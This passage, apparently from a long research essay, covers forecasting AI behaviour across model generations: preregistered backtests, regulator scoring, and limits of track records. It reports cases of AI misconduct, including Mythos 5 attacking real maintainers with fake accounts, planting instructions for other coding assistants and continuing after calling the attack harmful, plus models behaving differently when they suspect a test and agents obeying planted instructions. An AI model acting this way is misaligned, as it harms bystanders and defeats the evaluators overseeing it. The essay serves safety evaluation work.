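| Sexual content | 47.1 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 46.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 20.1 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 9.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Help with violent crime | 22.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Across the 11 categories, the average error (a geometric mean) fell from a factor of 1.9 in the system card to 1.6 in April, and the April forecast was closer in eight of them. Some of the improvement may come from changes in sampling or grading. For example, the system card gives GPT-5.2's own rate of sexual content as 59.5, but the later paper gives 88.7.

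Only the March estimates could have informed the decision to release the model, and 10 of the 11 were too low. Comparing them with the system card's rates for GPT-5.2 would have predicted the right direction of change in only four categories. For emotional reliance, the comparison suggested a fall from 16.2 to 9.6, but the rate in use rose to 32.1. OpenAI used the estimates mainly to check for serious deterioration, and concluded that very large increases in misbehaviour were unlikely. The April forecasts are better evidence of what the improved simulation can do, but they reveal little about how well OpenAI could forecast when it had to decide.

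### A protocol for the next transition

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by taking five steps before the outcome is known.

1. Freeze the proxy, the grader and the categories. Deposit the prompts, settings, grading instructions and code in a dated archive that nobody on the team can edit.
2. Name the baseline and deposit its forecasts too. Persistence is the minimum. The code should read past rates directly from the data, since a person who copies them by hand can turn 267.7 into 74.
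3. State what will count as failure, both for this forecast and for the method as a whole.
4. Log every proxy tried, including any that the team dropped after a quick look.
5. Set a publication date, and publish the results whatever they show.

In the invented example, the evaluator forecasts that an agent will obey 80 of 10,000 planted instructions, and persistence gives 40. The failure condition might be that the forecast is wrong by more than a factor of two or that persistence comes closer. On a multiplicative scale, the two forecasts are equally close to a count of √(40 × 80) ≈ 57, so the evaluator's forecast succeeds if the count is between 57 and 160. The evaluator might also promise to abandon the whole method after two failures in the first five transitions.

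Evaluators will sometimes need to amend a registration, and banning amendments would only encourage them to hide the changes. Before anyone has seen the outcome, they can add a new version but should also score the old one, as Williams and colleagues did. Once someone has seen the outcome, they should report corrected results next to the registered ones and label them as corrected. Forecasts that nobody can score any more, such as OpenAI's for GPT-5.5, should stay in the record as missing, because leaving them out may make the record look better than it is.

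A good forecast can also fail because people act on it. If the forecast is that a model will obey many more planted instructions, the developer may retrain the model, and the predicted rise never happens. The evaluator should therefore keep a copy of the original model and run it on the new source's text in a closed test environment, so that the backtest is still possible after the developer fixes the problem for users.

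### Scoring by regulators and outside assessors

Companies have little reason to register forecasts that might embarrass them. Alan Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), proposes that a regulator could test how well they predict what their models will do. In Chan's example, a developer needs a licence to release a high-risk model and submits its own evaluation results. The regulator then builds a more varied set of tests of the same kind and describes them to the developer without letting it run them. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed at each task, and the regulator checks the predictions against the results. If the developer does little better than chance, the regulator could demand more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release until the predictions improve.

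Chan raises the objection that a developer could run the wider tests and skip the predictions. That works when the tests exist, but nobody can yet run a model on text from a stronger source model, so forecasts are more useful in that case than in Chan's example. Cheating is also harder, because the developer can't secretly run the test before forecasting. The developer could do so with archived models, so a regulator would need to choose combinations of source and tested model that the developer is unlikely to have tried, and limit its access to them.

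Chan suggests comparing the developer's score with that of a control group who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. The developer should at least outscore this group. For archived models, the control group would need to know as much about the later models' reputations as the proxy's designers do. The difference between the two scores would then show what the proxy adds.

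A regulator might also penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. Chan warns that developers would respond by overestimating everything, and suggests judging their reasoning as well or penalising consistent overestimates. Another option is to ask for a central estimate and a ceiling and score them separately, but exaggerated ceilings would take a long time to expose. If a developer says each ceiling has a 90% chance of holding, and every ceiling holds, it would take 29 independent forecasts to show at the 5% significance level that the ceilings are too high.

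A company doesn't need a regulator to prove when it made a forecast. It can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the forecast file, and release the file later so that anyone can check that the two match. But the hash doesn't show whether the forecasters had already seen the outcome, or how many other forecasts the company hashed. A company could publish a hash of a different forecast for every possible outcome, then release only the file with the correct forecast.

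An outside assessor working inside the company could prevent both kinds of cheating. Companies sometimes grant such access, as OpenAI did when METR spent six days on its premises after the Hugging Face attack. The assessor would keep and count every sealed forecast, and would also need to control access to the outcomes. Conversations with a new model accumulate on the company's servers from the day of release, and for GPT-5.4 readers have to trust the team's statement that nobody looked before 21 April. An assessor could keep the access logs, draw the sample and run the frozen grader without knowing the forecast, which would also remove any temptation to adjust the grading to match it.

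This would work only if the assessor took no part in building the proxy and could publish every score without the company's approval. Even then, the assessor couldn't stop employees from forming impressions of a model they use every day, so the forecasts would be most convincing if the company sealed them before release. The assessor would also need permission to open a forecast early, so that someone could act on a forecast of harm in time to prevent it, for example if agents were expected to start obeying one in ten planted orders to delete files.

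## Whether a good record carries over to the next generation

An honest record covers only past transitions, even if its forecasts were sealed in advance and scored by outsiders. Relying on it to trust the next forecast means assuming that the next transition will resemble the earlier ones in whatever made those forecasts succeed. That assumption can be false even if the record is entirely accurate.

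### Text that no weaker source can write

Suppose a coding agent receives messages from other agents that report security flaws and supply patches, and it installs a patch only after reproducing the flaw. Suppose also that weak source models mostly report flaws that don't exist, so the agent rejects their patches, including the malicious ones. At each transition, the evaluator correctly forecasts that the agent will install almost no malicious patches. Then a source model that can find real flaws reports one and supplies a patch containing a back door. The agent reproduces the flaw and installs the patch.

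The agent's behavior has not changed. The earlier forecasts succeeded because every source model had failed the agent's check, and more text from those models would not have shown what happens when a source model passes.

An evaluator can sometimes make up for an ability that a weak model lacks, for instance by giving it a real flaw that a person found and asking it to write the message around that flaw. This works only if people already have what the model is missing. They can't supply an attack that nobody has found, or the cure for cancer in Carlsmith's example.

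### New tools and permissions

Giving a source model a new tool can also make it more dangerous to its readers without making it more capable. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. During a test of hacking skills in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted a malicious change to a software project and created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into approving it. It also tried to plant instructions for other AI coding assistants.

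A model that can only reply within one conversation appears as one speaker. With internet access and a few accounts, the same model can look like several independent people who agree with each other. Proxy inputs it wrote without those accounts would contain nothing similar, so a forecast based on them could be far too low even though the capability gap is zero. Williams and colleagues warn that their results for the GPT-5 series are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do in the world.

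### When the tested model recognises the proxy

A model may behave differently when it notices that it is being tested. In a direct backtest, the tested model's ability to notice tests stays the same because the model doesn't change, but the inputs can look more or less like a test. Clumsy messages from a weak source may look made up by an evaluator, while a stronger source's messages look like ordinary work. If the tested model behaves better when it suspects a test, the forecast of bad behavior will be too low.

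*SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes models controlling robots, suggests how large this effect could be. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and the benchmark found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test where the right answer might be to refuse, but then carried out the hazardous instruction.

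Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 called the people it attacked "personas", as if they were part of the exercise, and often gave invalid reasons for thinking so. For example, it took a file of instructions for a coding assistant as proof that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers keep such files too.

To find out how much this belief mattered, Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary that Mythos 5 had made of its earlier work and let it continue in a simulated environment. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. A model's answers about its situation are therefore a poor guide to how it will act, and an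 evaluator can't correct a forecast for suspicion just by asking the model whether it is suspicious. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### How recognisable current tests are

Most traditional evaluations are easy to recognize as tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete records of its own work and label each as a test or as real use. For every type of traditional evaluation, it labelled 98.9 to 100% of the records as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The giveaways were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mislabelled came largely from people trying out the model or seeking help with schoolwork.

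Simulated deployment did much better. GPT-5.2 labelled simulated conversations as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of its rate for real ones. How often the model stated in its reasoning that somebody was testing its alignment, and how often it reasoned about grading or oversight, were also within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real conversations. The model reasoned about grading or oversight in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62 to 76% of the records from alignment evaluations.

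However, these simulations had GPT-5.2 continue its own conversations. They show that the simulated environment was inconspicuous, but in a forecast for a new model, that model continues conversations containing an older model's replies, and it might notice that it didn't write them. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, replaced some of the AI's replies in existing conversations and asked 14 models how likely it was that someone had tampered with a given reply. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.80, meaning that, given one original and one replaced reply, it would rate the replaced one as more suspicious 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

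When simply asked to continue, the models almost never remarked on the replacement. Some of their apparent skill came from superficial cues. In another experiment, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in one model's replies, and removing them substantially changed how often models disowned the text. An evaluator can remove such traces. The problem is also smaller when a model reads messages that openly come from other agents, because it has no reason to expect them to sound like itself.

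For tool use, the best evidence is OpenAI's test on coding work, in which the judge, running on GPT-5.4, mistook the fully equipped simulation for the real continuation 49.5% of the time. Over eight rounds, the team alternately improved the simulation and the judge's instructions. The result therefore means that GPT-5.4, with the best instructions the team found, could not tell the two apart.

### Why later models may see more

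A later model reads the same simulated text with more skill and may find a flaw that GPT-5.4 missed. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) describes one such skill that grows with model size. Models predict the next word more confidently when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's. This difference was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

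*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured how realistic audits made with the tool Petri seemed to several current models. Each model compared a record of an audit with one of real use. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged the audit more realistic in 14% of pairs, Sonnet 4.6 in 10%, Opus 4.8 in 2% and GPT-5.5 in 1%. These models differ in more than capability, so the numbers don't establish a trend. However, the UK institute also had trouble with realism when it reran the Mythos 5 incident. Its simulation gave usable results for seven models, but the investigators left out GPT-6 Astra because it was too aware of being in a simulation.

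Training can also make a model more aware of being tested, as a side effect. OpenAI reports in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that the share of alignment tests in which o3's reasoning mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6% during one stretch of its training. That stretch was meant to improve capabilities and included no alignment tests.

A fall in such remarks would not be reassuring either, because a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). In one of OpenAI's tests, which tempts the model to falsify a log, reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples between the end of that training and o3's release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model began to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing out its reasoning about the test.

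An evaluator should repeat the recognition test for every new model tested and look for the cause when the result gets worse. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. The simulation needs repair if a model grows suspicious of ordinary work in it, but if the model grows suspicious only of certain messages, the fault lies in the proxy inputs.

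Even a perfect result on a recognition test would not show that the imitations can stand in for a future model's text, because the test compares imitations with real samples and a future model has not produced any. A message can pass as the work of today's agents and still lack the working attack that later agents will include.

### A source that adapts to its reader

Evaluators usually collect a weaker model's outputs once and then run the tested model on them. A stronger model may instead revise its outputs based on the tested model's responses. If the tested model is available for download, the stronger model can try thousands of versions on a private copy and send only the one that works.

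Ahlqvist and colleagues built something similar, but to make audits more realistic rather than to cause harm. For each message, Sonnet 4.6 wrote four drafts and revised each twice with advice from a copy of the tested model. That copy also chose the version that looked most like real use.

The tested models then misbehaved in different ways. Sonnet 4.6, which had refused openly harmful requests in the standard audits, now went along with harm that was part of routine work or built up gradually, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. The overall score for worrying behaviour rose for three of the four models. It fell for GPT-5.5 because the realistic audits lacked the dramatic situations in which it had acted drastically on its own.

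Adaptation can therefore raise or lower a rate, and a record built on fixed messages won't show which. A fairer backtest would give both source models the same number of attempts and the same access to the reader's responses. The evaluator could then see whether the stronger source gains more from each attempt.

### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures matter even if they almost never happen. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would contain 0.1 cases on average, so the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. For a 95% chance, the evaluator would need to simulate about 30 million conversations.

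A track record doesn't help, because it would look perfect while the danger grew. Suppose the rate of catastrophes rises a hundredfold in one transition, from one in a billion conversations to one in 10 million. If the evaluator samples 1 million conversations before the transition and 1 million after, there is a 90% chance that neither sample contains a catastrophe. The evaluator would then score a forecast of "no cases" as correct both times. If the rate rises by the same factor again, the next million conversations will contain about 10 catastrophes.

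Evaluators can do better by oversampling the conversations where failure is most likely and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a working attack and the tested model helps with one attack in 100, so it fails in one conversation in 10 million. A test on 1,000 conversations that all contain working attacks would produce about 10 failures, and dividing the measured rate by 100,000 gives the overall failure rate. But the evaluator must know in advance which conversations are dangerous and how common they will be, and must have some to test. If the danger comes from an ability that only the next source model has, the evaluator lacks all three.

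### The argument from small steps

The best reason to expect each generation of models to resemble the last is that models change gradually. Carlsmith argues that no single generation has to make the whole leap from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI, and that a generation people get right can help them with the next. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* makes the same case against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book predicts that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone. The post credits most of its content to Paul Christiano, Carlsmith and others. It answers the objection that this merely divides one huge change into many small ones by arguing that oversight effort grows with capability, because more capable AI also does more of the checking.

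This reasoning comes from work on AI safety, but it also applies to forecasting from proxy inputs. If each source model writes much like its predecessor, a forecast across one transition should be nearly right. The evaluator can then measure the rate on the new source and use it to forecast across the next transition.

The fresh measurement is essential because small errors otherwise multiply. If an evaluator bases each forecast on the previous one and is too low by a factor of 1.3 every time, the forecast will be too low by a factor of 1.3⁵ ≈ 3.7 after five transitions. If each error is as likely to be too high as too low, the errors partly cancel, and the typical total error is a factor of e^(√5 × ln 1.3) ≈ 1.8. With a fresh measurement at every transition, each forecast is off by a factor of only 1.3.

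Harm can accumulate even when each forecast is good. Suppose a tested model obeys 20 of 10,000 planted instructions, and the number rises by a factor of 1.3 at each transition to a new model. A persistence forecast, which assumes no change from one model to the next, will be within a factor of 1.5 every time, which many people would call a success. But after five transitions, the newest model obeys 74. Evaluators should therefore also compare each rate with the first rate in the record and set a limit on the total change.

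Yudkowsky and Soares expect a threshold beyond which a good record stops carrying over. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, quotes Soares's 2022 prediction that some AI will eventually generalise well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training. Its good behaviour, which developers had seen only in familiar situations, would fail at the same moment. Soares compares this to human evolution, which selected people for having offspring, yet people invented contraception.

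Quintin Pope sees no reason to expect a jump in the abilities of language models like the one in human abilities. In Pope's account, human abilities took off because people began to pass on ideas to each other in great quantity, which no other animal does, and language models already learn from human ideas in this way. The review objects that passing on ideas is only part of progress. People also judge which ideas make sense and build on the good ones, and an AI that learned to do this for itself could move far beyond what humans know.

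An evaluator doesn't have to settle this dispute about AI as a whole, because a reader's behaviour can jump even if capability rises smoothly. Participation in the attack on Hugging Face jumped once an agent had confirmed a working method. A source model that just fails to find the method and one that just succeeds could be a point apart on a capability index. The argument from small steps is therefore convincing for effects that vary by degree, such as those of clearer or more persuasive writing, but weak where the source's text either works or doesn't.

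### Testing the assumption

Evaluators can measure how quickly a proxy gets worse as transitions become larger, although nobody can test directly whether the next transition will be like the others. For each pair of source models, they can plot the forecast error against the capability gap. Suppose typical errors are 1.2 at a gap of 3 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 1.4 at 6 points and 2 at 12. The error then grows by about 6% per point, which suggests an error of 2.3 at a gap of 14 points, about a year's progress. If the error at 12 points were 10 instead of 2, something would have changed between 6 and 12 points, and the record would support forecasts only for gaps of up to 6 points.

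For wide gaps, the evaluator has to deliberately forecast from a source model several generations old and ignore the models in between. On the rates that Williams and colleagues published for nine kinds of disallowed content, the persistence forecast had a median error of a factor of 1.5 over one transition, also 1.5 over two, and 2.2 over all three, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Three errors of 1.5 in the same direction would have compounded to 3.4, and three in random directions to about 2.0. So most of the changes seem to have partly cancelled out, although this is a single series of four models and the changes concern the models' own replies.

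An explanation of why the proxy works is even more useful if it also predicts where the proxy should fail. In the earlier example, the evaluator might believe that the careful coding agent installs a patch whenever it can reproduce the flaw. With two archived source models, the evaluator can separate the flaws that both models can find from those that only the stronger one can find. If the belief is right, forecasts from the weaker model should be about right for the first group and too low for the second. Giving the weaker model the flaws it missed should make the second group's forecasts about right too. If the forecasts are too low for both groups, something else also matters, perhaps the stronger model's more persuasive wording.

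An evaluator who has confirmed such an explanation knows which change to watch for. Climate scientists had no confirmed explanation for most of their emergent constraints, and they did not learn that many had weakened until a new generation of climate models arrived.

It also helps to change one thing at a time. Carlsmith recommends separating increases in an AI's capability from its first access to dangerous options, because new abilities probably alter its psychology less predictably than new options do. He contrasts offering a kind person the chance to kill you and steal your money with giving that person an intelligence-enhancing drug first. For source models, a developer could release the stronger model with the old tools, let evaluators run a backtest, and add the new tools later. If a forecast is then wrong, the evaluator will know which change caused the error.

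### When a record lapses

People should fix the conditions for no longer relying on a record in advance, as they should the forecasts. The limits in the table are only examples.

| What changes | Example of a limit |
|---|---|
| The gap between source models | It is wider than any gap in the record |
| What the source can do | It breaks into a target that defeated every earlier source |
| The source's tools or permissions | It can open accounts or write to other agents' memory |
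| How easily the tested model spots proxies | It labels them as tests more than twice as often as real inputs |
| The source's access to the reader | It can download the tested model or see its refusals |
| How people use the system | A new product or a connection to an outside service changes the inputs |
| The accuracy of the forecasts | Two of the last five missed by more than a factor of two |

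Williams and colleagues write that old conversations could become unrepresentative because of new products and connections, world events, seasonal habits, and privacy rules that change which conversations a company may sample.

A lapse need not affect every claim. If source models gain the ability to open accounts, the record immediately stops supporting an upper limit on obeyed instructions, because a single new kind of message could break that limit. The ranking of common faults, such as fabricating facts more often than leaking passwords, may well still hold. The evaluator can also keep the old transitions and count them again if the first few backtests under the new conditions produce errors similar in size to the old ones.

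Someone also has to act when a condition is met. Suppose the tested model has permission to install software on the advice of a company's source models, and the company then gives those source models internet access. The record for that permission ends as soon as they have access, not at the next scheduled review. The company could require a person to approve each installation until the evaluator has measured the tested model on messages from the newly connected sources.
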